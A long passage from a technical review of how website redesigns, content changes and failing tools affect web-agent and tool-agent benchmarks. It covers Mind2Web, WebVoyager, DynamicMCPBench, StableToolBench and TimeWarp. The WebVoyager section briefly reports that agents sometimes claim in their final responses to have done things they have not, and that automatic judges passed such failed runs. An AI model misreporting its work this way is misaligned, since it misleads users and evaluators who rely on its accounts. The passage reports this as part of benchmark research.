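The replacement counts measure how often tasks break, but not how well agents do on the tasks that are still possible. In 2024, two groups compared agents' performance on saved and live pages. The models they used are now far behind the best systems, so their results are useful only as history and for what they show about the method.

Pan and colleagues tested three agents on 40 tasks from the Mind2Web-Live test set. Two used general models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The third was MindAct, which Deng and colleagues had built for the original Mind2Web dataset. In MindAct, a small model shortlists elements on the page, and a larger model trained on the Mind2Web snapshots picks one of them and an operation to perform on it.

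Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested web agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. Their agent, SeeAct, has GPT-4V look at a screenshot, describe the next action in words, and then match the description to an element on the page. In a second version, a human finds the element that matches the model's description. The researchers compared SeeAct with GPT-4 and with FLAN-T5-XL, a model trained on the snapshots in the same way as MindAct. On the live sites, human annotators judged whether each task succeeded. The table gives the percentage of whole tasks each agent completed.

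| Agent | Saved pages, no errors | Saved pages, one error allowed | Live sites | Live sites, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pan and colleagues, 40 tasks** | | | | |
| MindAct | 10.0 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| **Zheng and colleagues, 90 tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-4 | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 | – |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 | – |
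| SeeAct | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 | – |
| SeeAct, human finds the element | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 | – |

MindAct did worse on the live sites by both measures, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better. Pan and colleagues conclude that MindAct, which was trained on the snapshots, doesn't generalise well to the live web a year later. That would be expected if MindAct had learned to rely on old page designs. The result also counts against the prediction that systems trained on Mind2Web would transfer easily.

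But a model could also lose its lead on live sites without any drift. Scoring on saved pages rewards an agent for making the same choices as the Mechanical Turk worker, which is what training on the workers' recordings teaches, and live sites don't reward that imitation. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar reversal within a year of Mind2Web's publication. FLAN-T5-XL beat GPT-4 on saved pages by every measure, but GPT-4 completed more tasks on the live sites. The researchers attribute the gap between saved and live scores to tasks often having several valid solutions, of which the recording contains only one.

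Differences in scoring can make an agent's results on live sites better or worse than its results on saved pages. Suppose a task has eight steps, and at the third the agent clicks a link that leads to the same place as the recorded button. On saved pages that step is marked wrong and the task fails, but on the live site the agent can continue. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes two smaller mismatches of this kind. Scoring on Mind2Web can reject an element that does the same job as the recorded one but sits deeper in the page's code. It also marks a step wrong if the agent clicks a text box before typing in it.

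If the third click is a real mistake, an agent tested on saved pages still sees the correct fourth page next and can get the remaining steps right. On the live site, it lands on the wrong page and has to notice and recover. Testing on saved pages therefore penalizes alternative routes too much and real mistakes too little, and the balance will vary from agent to agent.

The one-error allowance also differs between the two settings. Pan and colleagues forgave one wrong step on saved pages but one missed key node on the live sites. Tasks in Mind2Web-Live average about eight steps but only four or five key nodes.

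The samples are also very small. MindAct was tested on 40 tasks, so its drop from 10.0% to 7.5% means it completed three tasks on the live sites instead of four on saved pages. With one error allowed, it completed five instead of ten. Even if every task it completed on the live sites was one it had also completed on saved pages, that drop of five would fall just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

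Live scores also depend on where the browser is. Pan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the 104 test tasks through servers in several countries. It completed 16.5% of them from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. The websites may have shown different pages in each country or blocked some visitors. The gap between the American and British results is larger than MindAct's entire drop under strict scoring, even though it doesn't require the websites to change over time.

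Neither comparison includes the tasks that drift had made impossible, though leaving them out was fair to the agents. Pan and colleagues had already removed expired tasks. Zheng and colleagues updated the dates in time-sensitive tasks, such as flight searches, and replaced tasks that website changes had invalidated with new ones. Isolating the effect of a redesign requires sandbox sites, such as those that Ishmam and Marino built.

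### The drop from 90% on WebVoyager to 61%

Xue and colleagues published another comparison that is easy to mistake for evidence of drift. By early 2025, developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier live benchmark with tasks on 15 websites. On Online-Mind2Web, where human annotators judged every run, OpenAI's Operator did best of six agents, completing 61.3% of tasks. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four completed between 28% and 31%.

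Both benchmarks send agents to current websites, so website changes can't easily explain why one score is so much lower. If anything, those changes should have hurt WebVoyager more because its tasks are older, although some testers update the tasks before using them. The paper attributes the gap to harder tasks, fewer shortcuts and stricter judging.

WebVoyager's tasks came from modified Mind2Web tasks, which a language model used as examples to generate more. Many of the resulting tasks need little navigation. Xue and colleagues showed this with a simple agent that runs one Google search, opens a result and looks for the answer there. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of 100 sampled from Online-Mind2Web. On Online-Mind2Web, it solved nearly half of the easy tasks, which take a person up to five steps, and about 3% of the hard ones, which take at least 11. In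 their main experiment, they gave each agent a starting website and told it not to use Google.

WebVoyager's automatic judge takes the agent's final response into account, and agents sometimes claim to have done things they haven't. When Xue and colleagues applied this judge to runs on their own tasks, it agreed with human annotators only 74% to 79% of the time, depending on which model it used. In many of the disagreements, the judge had passed a failed run.

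How much each cause contributed is unclear, because the WebVoyager scores came from developers' own reports rather than a rerun with the same agents and judges. But Operator's mistakes also suggest that redesigns weren't the main problem. Of its errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, and 19.6% involved navigation. It often overlooked a limit on a number or date in the instructions, or entered the wrong range. It sometimes missed a less common feature of a site, which could happen because of a recent redesign or simply because the site was unfamiliar.

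### Leading scores in 2026 and who judged them

Scores on Online-Mind2Web have risen a lot since then. Steel.dev, a browser-automation vendor, runs a tracker called *Online-Mind2Web* that collects results from developers and researchers. It was last updated on 16 April 2026, so it leaves out models released since. Princeton's HAL leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* lists only results that its team has reproduced, but the team has paused adding new models.

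| System | Score | Who judged or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | The developer, with its own automatic judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | OpenAI, with a screenshot-based judge |
| Navigator, from Yutori | 78.7% | Human judges |
| Navigator, from Yutori | 64.7% | WebJudge |
| Operator, in 2025 | 61.3% | Human judges for Xue and colleagues |
| SeeAct with GPT-5 | 42.3% | The HAL team, in its own runs |

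In the two Navigator rows, the same system scores 14 points higher with human judges than with WebJudge, so the choice of judge matters a lot. But in Yutori's tests, Claude 4.5 scored higher with WebJudge (59.3%) than with human judges (55.0%). No fixed correction would therefore make the 97.0% comparable with Operator's 61.3%, and Steel.dev itself advises caution in comparing rows. The highest score it attributes to human judges is Navigator's 78.7%. Scores also depend on the agent program used with the model. GPT-5 scored 42.3% with SeeAct on the HAL leaderboard and 32.0% in its other entry.

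More human-judged results may follow. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic evaluation and has outsourced the human evaluation. Careerflow, which supplies human annotators, says it is now the official partner for this work. OpenAI has also begun to use the benchmark to measure speed. Its September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that agents finish tasks on "the Mind2Web benchmark" 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol, through both the new model and faster software around it.

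These scores don't measure how much website changes reduce an agent's performance, because the maintainers replace tasks that those changes make impossible. An agent could score 97% on the current set and still fail whenever a user asks it to repeat a procedure it saved before a redesign.

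## Repeating recorded tool calls and re-checking old answers

An agent's score can change between two tests because of the model, the program that carries out the model's decisions, the judge or the websites. In *WebFovea*, Han (2026) reports that the official score of Han's web agent in a competition on live sites rose from 31.0 to 57.0 between 29 August and 2 September 2026, with the same model throughout. The websites can't have become that much easier in five days, so most of the gain probably came from repairs to the program. Before the first submission, Han had already fixed a fault that placed every click at three-quarters of its intended coordinates. An observer could mistake that fault for an agent confused by a redesigned site.

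Testers can measure change more cleanly by leaving the agent out. They save the calls that solved a task, or the answers an agent gave, and later resend the calls or judge the answers again. The agent makes no new choices, so any difference comes from the service, the web page, the network or the judge. Pan and colleagues did this with recorded steps on websites. Replaying is easier with tools, because a recorded call is only a tool's name and a set of values, which a program can resend exactly.

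Repeating a recorded call doesn't show how an agent would adapt, though. If a service renames a parameter, the recorded call fails, but an agent that reads the current tool list might use the new name. A recorded call can also still work when an agent would instead pick a similar tool added since the recording.

### How DynamicMCPBench repeats its calls

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from recorded tool calls. A language-model agent pursues a goal on live MCP servers while the system records its calls, and another model condenses each successful recording into a test task. The benchmark has 1,845 tasks on 121 servers. To check how well the recordings can be reproduced, a program sends the calls again and classifies each one.

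Suppose a recorded call asked a company register for a firm's directors and got three names. The table gives invented examples of what could happen when the call is repeated.

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | The new result matches the recording | The same three names |
| Drifted | The call succeeds but the result differs | A fourth director appears |
| Schema drift | The call fails because the interface changed | The tool no longer accepts `company_id` |
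| State decay | The call fails because something it refers to has gone | The register has deleted the firm's record |
| Unresolved | The call fails for a reason the program can't establish | The server doesn't reply |
| Quarantined | A check before the call finds something missing on the testers' side | The testers have no access key |
| Skipped | The program never sends the call, because the server can change data | The tool files documents with the register |

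Kamiński and colleagues sampled up to three trajectories per server, excluding servers that can change data. This gave 246 trajectories from 100 servers. Some trajectories also called other servers, so the completed calls covered 113 servers.

The program sent each server one request at a time. In an earlier run it had sent simultaneous requests, and nine of ten Wikipedia trajectories failed because the testers' own traffic exceeded the server's limit. If the testers had not found the cause, the failures would have looked like decay.

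### Two-thirds of completed calls returned something different

Of the 938 repeated calls that completed, 33% returned the same result as before and 67% succeeded with a different one. Only 0.4%, about four calls, failed because a schema had changed or state no longer existed. All four seem to have been in geography and weather, where 13% of 30 calls failed this way, so a single changed tool could explain them.

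The share of identical results varied widely by subject:

| Domain | Servers | Completed calls | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tooling | 10 | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 16 | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tooling | 9 | 115 | 36% |
| Industry and business | 5 | 41 | 29% |
| Reference and knowledge | 6 | 48 | 27% |
| Geography and weather | 6 | 30 | 27% |
| Law and compliance | 27 | 432 | 26% |
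| Government statistics | 4 | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 3 | 47 | 19% |
| Other domains | 27 | 61 | 43% |

Kamiński and colleagues attribute the high figure for developer tools to their versioned content, which people rarely rewrite. The figures are low for scholarly and government sources, which often return ranked search results whose order can change from one day to the next.

Law servers accounted for 46% of the calls, mostly through one publisher's servers for different countries. Some of these servers returned identical results every time, and others almost never did. Statutes don't usually change that fast, so the servers that rarely matched may have changed the order or format of their results more than the substance. Leaving out law servers raises the overall share of identical results to about 38%.

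The "drifted" class therefore includes more than content drift. If the register renames the field `directors` to `officers` in its replies, the call still succeeds but the text differs, so the program records the call as drifted even though the interface changed, not the content. The same happens when a service silently ignores an old filter and returns an unfiltered list. Kamiński and colleagues don't say how many of the 67% are interface changes like these.

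They also don't state how much time passed between the recordings and the repeats, so nobody can convert the 67% into a monthly rate. They expect the numbers to change if someone repeats the exercise a week later. An earlier measurement on a far smaller set of servers found the same rate of 36%, which they take as evidence that the decay isn't specific to their sample. The match may be partly luck, since the average depends heavily on the mix of domains.

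### The 320 calls that failed without a clear cause

These percentages cover completed calls only. Another 320 calls failed for unresolved reasons, 40 were quarantined and 28 were skipped. Excluding the 320 failed calls keeps brief network faults from counting as decay, but it also leaves out servers that have shut down for good. Kamiński and colleagues acknowledge this and give an upper bound of 26% broken calls, instead of 0.4%, which assumes that every unresolved failure is permanent.

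Of the 1,258 calls the program sent that could have worked, roughly a quarter returned the same result, half returned a different one, and a quarter failed. The program retried only once, and Kamiński and colleagues say that telling dead endpoints from unreliable ones would require retries spread over hours.

The exclusions also affect some subjects far more than others. Security servers completed seven calls and left 69 unresolved, and servers for local infrastructure completed none. Results based only on completed calls would barely show that these servers had almost stopped responding. Some of the unresolved failures are probably permanent, because many MCP servers stopped working during the three months in which Liu and colleagues tested them.

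Leaving out servers that can change data creates another gap. These servers account for 12% of the benchmark's tasks, including the bookings and edits where a misread call would do the most harm. Testers can't safely repeat those calls on a real account.

### Scoring agents on the recorded responses

Because so many results change, Kamiński and colleagues compare models on recorded responses, a method they call deterministic replay. When the agent makes a call, the system looks for a sufficiently similar recorded call and returns the saved result. One task asks for the financial health and recent performance of Apple, Microsoft and Google. The scorer checks that the agent fetched quarterly earnings, balance sheets, a year of price history from either of two tools, and other data. It doesn't compare the agent's answer with old share prices.

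If there is no similar recording, the agent gets an error, even if the call would have worked on the live server. This is one reason the scorer is strict. Human reviewers made 975 judgements on one model's runs. They would have passed 230 of the 461 cases that the scorer failed, but rejected only 26 of the 514 that it passed. The top score among 24 models, 51.2% of tasks solved in all three attempts, is therefore probably too low. Replay scores also don't measure how an agent handles an interface that has changed since the recording.

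### ToolBench and its missing APIs

Public tools had caused the same trouble before MCP existed. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built a collection called ToolBench using APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers publish them. They gathered 53,190 APIs, removed unreliable ones, such as those that returned "not found" errors, and kept 16,464. ChatGPT then wrote tasks for these APIs and solved them with real calls. Qin and colleagues didn't set a single reference path for each test task, partly because they knew the APIs would vary over time.

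Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) rechecked the collection for *StableToolBench* within about eight months of its release. GPT-4 Turbo wrote calls to the APIs from their documentation, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the failed calls were to unavailable APIs, and some lacked authorisation.

The remaining 55.6% overstates how many APIs had disappeared. A model wrote new calls, so a badly chosen value could make a working API return an error. Guo and colleagues also traced some errors to faults in how ToolBench had processed its local copy of the documentation.

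They also reran four older methods and got lower pass rates than ToolBench's published ones. The missing APIs probably contributed, but the automatic judge was also unstable. When the researchers ran one method three times on the same 200 tasks, its pass rates were 50.5%, 46.5% and 55.0%. The judge also decided whether each task was solvable, and the number it labeled solvable ranged from 116 to 168 across runs. A task labeled unsolvable counted as a pass whatever the agent answered, so a dead API could in principle have raised a score.

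To isolate the effect of tool availability, Guo and colleagues made 10%, 20% or 50% of working tools return a failure message. They scored the agents with a more consistent judge, and performance fell considerably as more tools failed.

Their replacement benchmark answers each call in up to three ways:

1. It looks for the same call in a store of 164,980 saved responses.
2. If there is none, it tries the real API.
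3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo invents a response from the documentation and up to five saved examples.

The system saves each new response for reuse. With this setup, disabling half of the tools no longer changed scores by more than the normal variation. The store already held calls from older models' earlier runs, so it covered 96% to 97% of their calls. For newer models the share was 76% to 91%, so they relied more on the real APIs and the invented responses.

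Guo and colleagues kept the 765 of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks that a panel of three language models labeled solvable. This selection is rough, since the models' labels matched those of human annotators only 71% to 82% of the time.

Researchers still use this version. *CodeTool* (2025) adopted it because many of the original tools were inaccessible. *ParaTool* (2026) lists quota limits, changes of response format, and endpoints going offline among the problems it addresses. An API that a tester can't reach because of a quota limit can still work for a paying customer.

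### Agents' answers judged again after 20 and 30 days

Evaluators can recheck old answers in much the same way as old calls. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 77 everyday tasks, such as recommending a bag under $75 for a full day's hike, and requires them to cite web pages for their claims. The evaluation program opens each cited page as it is on the day of judging and checks whether it supports the claim. A model then scores the work against a rubric written for the task.

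Huang and colleagues saved a set of outputs for all 77 tasks and judged them three times:

| Time of judging | Average score |
|---|---|
| Shortly after the runs | 68.98% |
| 20 days later | 63.01% |
| 30 days later | 61.42% |

The outputs' score fell 7.6 points, or 11%, although their text hadn't changed. Inconsistent judging can't easily explain a drop that large, because when Huang and colleagues judged another fixed run five times on the same evidence, the scores ranged only from 85.52% to 86.26%. That test doesn't cover differences in fetching pages, though, such as when a shop's site loads one day and blocks the program the next.

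The score fell by six points in the first 20 days and by 1.6 points in the next ten. This slowdown would make sense if the facts that change fastest, such as sale prices, went out of date first, but three measurements of one set of outputs are too few to establish the pattern.

Content drift probably accounts for most of the loss. Huang and colleagues give prices, review counts and availability as examples of content that changes, but they don't break down the lost points by cause. A moved page could also lower the score. If the program can't open a cited page, it marks the claim as unverified rather than false, but the model that scores the work still receives that finding.

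Huang and colleagues also ran three agents from scratch twice, 30 days apart, and judged each run promptly. These fresh runs showed no systematic decline, so the agents could still find current information after a month of changes to the web. This is weak evidence about redesigns because the benchmark's standard setup appears to have no graphical browser, and agents that fetch a page's text are hardly affected when a button moves. Ordinary variation between runs could also hide a small decline.

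### Reference answers that no longer matched the site

A benchmark's reference answers also go out of date. Han developed the WebFovea agent on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, a benchmark published in 2026 that tests whether agents can find facts on live websites. Taking the best result for each task across all runs, Han counted about 55 correct answers. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the site. Definitions can differ when, for example, one source gives a gas's global warming potential over 100 years and another over 20.

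Only the outdated answers count as drift. A difference in definition may have existed when someone wrote the task, and Han doesn't count the two separately. Reference answers can also be wrong from the start. Reviewers for Kamiński and colleagues found 99% of the questions they checked valid, but the reference answer fully correct in only 79% of cases. Han suggests saving a dated screenshot of the evidence with each answer, which would let researchers tell an outdated answer from one that was always wrong.

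Another 16 tasks used sites that Han's network couldn't reach, though those sites may still have been open to visitors from other countries or networks. The 13 disputed answers make up about 15% of the remaining tasks, which the agent could attempt. That figure is rough because Han, who also built the agent, calls the counts approximate, and because some tasks belong to more than one group.

### How much of the change is interface drift

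In the repeated MCP calls, changed results outnumbered failures with a proven cause by roughly 150 to one. If all the unresolved failures were permanent, the ratio would be only about two to one. Content drift is probably the most common reason an old recording no longer matches, but changed or retired tools could have broken anywhere from under 1% to about a quarter of the calls. If some of the changed results reflect a new response format, the share of interface drift would be higher still.

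The low figure of 0.4% is also consistent with the many more changes that Liu and colleagues found in version histories. A recorded call usually still works after someone adds a new description, an extra tool or an optional parameter, because it uses the old name and values and no model reads the new text. Those edits can still mislead an agent, so repeating recorded calls will miss some of the changes that matter most to agents.

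A repeat study could narrow the range by saving each tool's schema along with the call. If only the values in the reply had changed, and not its fields or the tool's schema, that would be content drift, unless the service had changed what the call does without announcing it. Retrying failed calls over several days would show which endpoints were gone and which were only temporarily down.

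## Controlled experiments with redesigned websites

To measure how well an agent handles a redesign, testers can run it on sandbox sites and change only the interface. Unlike replaying a recorded call, this tests the agent's choices. The most thorough experiment of this kind is TimeWarp, a benchmark that Ishmam and Marino built from three websites, each with six designs.

### Three sites in six designs

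The three sites are a Wikipedia-style encyclopedia, a BBC-style news site, and a shop with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. Versions 1 to 5 of each site follow the history of web design from around 2000 to the mid-2020s. Version 6 is a minimal design that isn't tied to any era. All six versions of a site use the same stored articles or products.

Ishmam and Marino wrote 231 goals by hand. One is to find how many sound bars the shop sells for under $150, and another is to order a small black record player and report the confirmation code. Pairing every goal with every version gives 1,386 tasks. They kept 128 goals for training and tested agents three times on each of the other 103. For nearly all goals, a program checks only the agent's final answer, so an agent isn't penalized for taking a different route through a new design.

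The designs differ in how they work as well as how they look. On the oldest version of the encyclopedia, the search box is at the bottom of the page and accepts only exact titles, and long articles have no table of contents. Later versions move the box to the top and suggest titles as the visitor types. On the modern news site, the agent has to click an icon before it can enter a search, and the modern shop shows pop-up advertisements. An average shop page has about 4 controls in the plain design and 35 in the modern one, a much larger change than in the encyclopedia.

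These sites are recreations that Ishmam and Marino built from archived pages with the help of coding agents. The archive had no article pages from Wikipedia's 2001 design, so they inferred the article layout from the home page. Versions 1 to 4 of the shop resemble Amazon, but version 5 resembles the retailer Temu. The long time span also makes the test severe. Version 4 of the encyclopedia represents Wikipedia's look from 2005 to 2022, so an agent in ordinary use would rarely face a change as large as the one from version 1 to version 5.

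### Agents that read screenshots and agents that read text

Ishmam and Marino tested open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, because they also wanted to train them and needed access to their weights. The table shows how often two models, Alibaba's Qwen-3 VL 8B and Google's Gemma-3 12B, completed the test tasks without this additional training. Both accept images as well as text. Figures are percentages, and the last column is the difference between the best and worst versions.

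| Model and input | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, HTML | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, marked screenshots | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, plain screenshots | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
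| Gemma-3 12B, accessibility tree | 19.7 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 15.8 | 21.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B, marked screenshots | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 | 7.4 |

With marked screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B's scores varied by 18.8 points across designs, more than twice as much as with either kind of text. Ishmam and Marino's explanation is that a page from 2001 looks very different from a modern one but differs less in its code and text outline. Old pages also have simpler code, which can help an agent that reads text. Qwen-3 VL 8B did best with HTML on version 1, the design on which it did worst with marked screenshots. On the version 1 encyclopedia, several image-reading models never found the search box and kept clicking on things that weren't controls.

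The evidence for this difference comes mainly from the Qwen models. Gemma-3 12B's scores varied by about the same number of points with marked screenshots as with text, but the variation was proportionally larger with screenshots because the scores were lower.

The smaller gaps are also partly chance. If the design made no difference and an agent had a 24% chance of success on each of its 309 attempts per version, the gap between its best and worst of six versions would still average about six points, assuming the attempts were independent. The gap expected by chance is probably somewhat smaller because every version uses the same goals, but a gap of seven or eight points is still weak evidence that a redesign hurt a text-reading agent. A gap of 18.8 points is far too large for chance to explain.

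The very low scores make the results harder to interpret. With plain screenshots, Qwen-3 VL 8B looks the most stable in the table only because it fails almost every task. Even with marked screenshots, on the site version where it does best, it fails nearly four tasks in five, so most of its failures have a cause other than an unfamiliar design. These results don't show how much a redesign would lower the success rate of an agent that normally completes 90% of its tasks. Such an agent's score could fall further, but the agent may also be better at working out a new page.

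People scored 97.1% on every version, which suggests that the designs don't make the goals harder to achieve for a competent user. But the scores are identical partly because of the procedure. Participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen version. They then retried only the tasks they had failed and some of the harder ones they had solved, this time on all six versions. For the remaining tasks, the results on the other five versions are assumed.

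### What happens after training on one design

Developers often start training a web agent with behaviour cloning, which adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to produce the next step in recordings of solved tasks. In the plain form, the model learns only the actions, such as a click or a search term. Ishmam and Marino also used a fuller form, in which the model also learns the reasoning, plan and notes that accompany each action.

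The table shows Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, reading the accessibility tree after different kinds of training on a single version.

| Training | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 | v5 | v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1, full responses | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5, full responses | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
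| Version 6, actions only | 17.5 | 19.4 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 17.8 | 18.1 |

The model trained on version 1 did steadily worse as the designs became more modern, with its success rate falling from 23.0% on version 1 to 9.7% on version 5. The untrained model scored 18.8% on version 5, so training on the oldest design roughly halved the model's success on a modern one. Ishmam and Marino conclude that failure depends on how much a site has changed, not just whether it has.

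The row for the model trained on version 6 has no such slope. That model did best on version 4, and on version 6 it scored 18.1%, below the 23.0% it scored without training. Training seems to have made it slightly worse at the benchmark rather than dependent on one design. The contrast likely arises because the model learned only actions, which seems to have taught it little, and because version 6 is a plain design with few peculiarities to learn. The average also hides at least one sharp drop. Across the three text models, the success rate after training on version 6 was only about 5% on the modern news site, which has a search icon, compared with more than 20% on the other news designs.

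Other results are also mixed. After training on version 1, Llama-3.1 8B, a model from Meta, scored 18.1% on version 1, 17.8% on version 4 and 7.1% on version 5, so its decline wasn't steady. For a Qwen-3 4B variant that reasons at length before acting, training on version 1 cut its success on that same version from 29.1% to 14.6%. An unfamiliar design can't explain that drop.

The results only partly support the claim that text agents become brittle after training on one version of a website. Training a small model on one old design can make it perform worse than the untrained model on much newer designs. The results don't show that training on one design always has this effect, or that it would happen over the two or three years between one redesign and the next.

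### Training on every design from a single plan

A recorded sequence of clicks fits only the design on which someone recorded it, and asking people to record every task again after each redesign is slow. The method that Ishmam and Marino propose asks people for something that survives a redesign, which is a plan. It works in five steps:

1. A planner made of several language models receives the goal and the correct answer, and drafts a plan.
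2. A person tries the task on one version of the site and refines the plan, adding checkpoints but nothing that depends on the design.
3. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, follows the plan on all six versions and finds the right controls on each.
4. A judge checks the results and discards the failures.
5. The smaller student model trains on the remaining recordings.

In one example, the goal is to find out whether the articles on biology and physics list biophysics as a related page or branch. The plan is to search for "Biology", check the related sections, do the same for "Physics", and report where biophysics appeared. The plan doesn't specify where the search box is, so the teacher has to find it at the bottom of the page in version 1 and at the top in version 6. The student learns from the two recordings to look in both places.

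The teacher, GPT-5, succeeded on 757 of the 768 training tasks (98.6%), but it followed plans written by someone who knew the answers, so this rate doesn't measure how well it copes with redesigns. In a small trial with plans that no person had refined, it succeeded on 60% to 70% of tasks. In a comparison on 20 goals, a person took 27 seconds per goal to refine a plan and nearly two minutes to record a solution by hand.

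In plain behaviour cloning, the student minimises −log π(*a* | *h*), where π is the probability it gives to the teacher's next action *a*, given the history *h* of what the agent has seen and written so far. The new method replaces *a* with the teacher's whole response (*a*, *c*, *p*, *m*), which adds the reasoning *c*, the plan *p* and the notes *m* it keeps in memory. At test time, the student gets no human plan or answer, so it has to produce both itself.

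The table compares the average success rates across all six versions when models trained on recordings from all six.

| Model | Untrained | Actions only | Actions and reasoning | Full responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 20.4 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 37.7 |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | 28.8 | 12.6 | 23.7 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 23.6 | 27.0 |

When trained on all six designs with actions only, every model did worse than before training. With full responses, Qwen-3 4B rose from 20.4% to 37.7%, and Llama-3.1 8B rose from almost zero to 27.0%. The thinking model did not improve, perhaps because the teacher's way of reasoning clashed with its own.

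Training did not close the gap between versions either. Qwen-3 4B's scores ranged over 4.5 points before training and 5.8 points after it, so its success rose by a similar amount on every design. Ishmam and Marino also report that the flip rate, the share of goals that an agent solves on some versions and fails on others, fell from 75% to 64%. They attribute these mixed results to the design, but luck can also produce them. An agent with a 20.4% chance of success on each attempt would get mixed results on about 75% of goals over six attempts, even if the design had no effect. At the trained agent's success rate of 37.7%, luck alone would give mixed results on 94% of goals, so the trained agent was much more consistent than luck would explain.

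The most relevant test for drift uses a design the student has never seen. After training on versions 1 to 5, Qwen-3 4B completed 29.7% of tasks on version 6, compared with 23.0% untrained. It did better, at 38.5%, when training included version 6. Llama-3.1 8B completed 26.2% on the unseen version, nearly the same as the 27.5% it reached when training included version 6. The thinking model completed 27.9%, slightly below its untrained 29.5%.

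Models trained on five versions also did much better on version 6 than models trained on one. But five versions supply about five times as many recordings, so the improvement could come from the variety, the extra data, or both. Version 6 may also be easy, since it is a stripped-down page rather than the next stage in the history of web design.

Ishmam and Marino give a theoretical argument for variety. If designs are random draws from some larger population, then with high probability

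expected loss on a new design ≤ training loss + *B*√(*c* / (2*kM*)) + *B*√(*c* / (2*k*)).

Here *k* is the number of designs in training, *M* is the number of examples from each, *B* is the largest possible loss, and *c* grows with the number of different models that training could produce. Collecting more examples from a single design shrinks only the middle term. Only adding designs shrinks the last term. The bound shows what should reduce the error, but it can't predict how large the error will be, because *B* and *c* are enormous for a real model. Successive designs of a website also aren't random draws, because each one develops out of the last.

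After a redesign, a developer could keep the old plans, rerun the teacher on the new site, and train the student again without new human work. But training on each new design in turn may make the student worse at the others. In one experiment, a model trained on version 6 and then on version 1 got worse at version 6. A plan also stops working if the site drops a feature it relies on. TimeWarp doesn't test this, because every goal stays possible on every version.

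### Skills saved on one site and used on another

An agent can also depend on an old interface through skills stored outside the model's weights. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns successful runs into small programs. After the agent solves a task, a language model rewrites some of the steps as a function, such as `search_product`, which clicks the search box, types the query and presses Enter. The agent saves the function only if a new run that uses it completes the task and each call changes something on the page.

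How long such a skill keeps working depends on which details of the site are hard-coded in it. `search_product` takes the search box's identifier as an argument, so the agent can read the current one from the page each time it calls the skill. Another skill, `open_marketing_reviews`, always clicks links called "Marketing" and "All Reviews", so it would break if the site renamed either one.

Wang and colleagues let the agent collect skills on sandbox sites and then tested it on real sites of the same kind: Target instead of a sandbox shop, Reddit instead of a sandbox forum, and Google Maps instead of OpenStreetMap. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ran ten queries on each site. For comparison, they also tested an agent without stored skills and one that stores written workflows in its memory.

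| Agent | Target | Reddit | Google Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored skills | 80.0 | 40.0 | 63.3 |
| Written workflows | 80.0 | 56.7 | 100.0 |
| Written workflows, updated on the new site | 80.0 | 63.3 | 100.0 |
| Programs | 90.0 | 76.7 | 93.3 |
| Programs, updated on the new site | 90.0 | 76.7 | 93.3 |

The old skills helped more than they hurt. The search skill worked on Target without changes, but the sorting skill didn't, because it picks an option from a drop-down menu and Target opens a sidebar instead. The agent often noticed the mismatch and rarely tried to use the skill. This is an advantage over a recorded browser script, which runs its next step even if the page no longer matches the script. Letting the agent revise its skills on the new site shortened its runs by less than half a step on average and didn't raise its success rate.

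With only ten queries per site, the ten-point gain on Target is one more completed task. Moving between two shops also differs from redesigning one. A redesign may leave most skills intact and so make reuse easier, but an agent may also be more inclined to rely on its old skills on a site it recognises. The GitLab upgrades in *SKILL.nb* are closer to how a site changes in practice.

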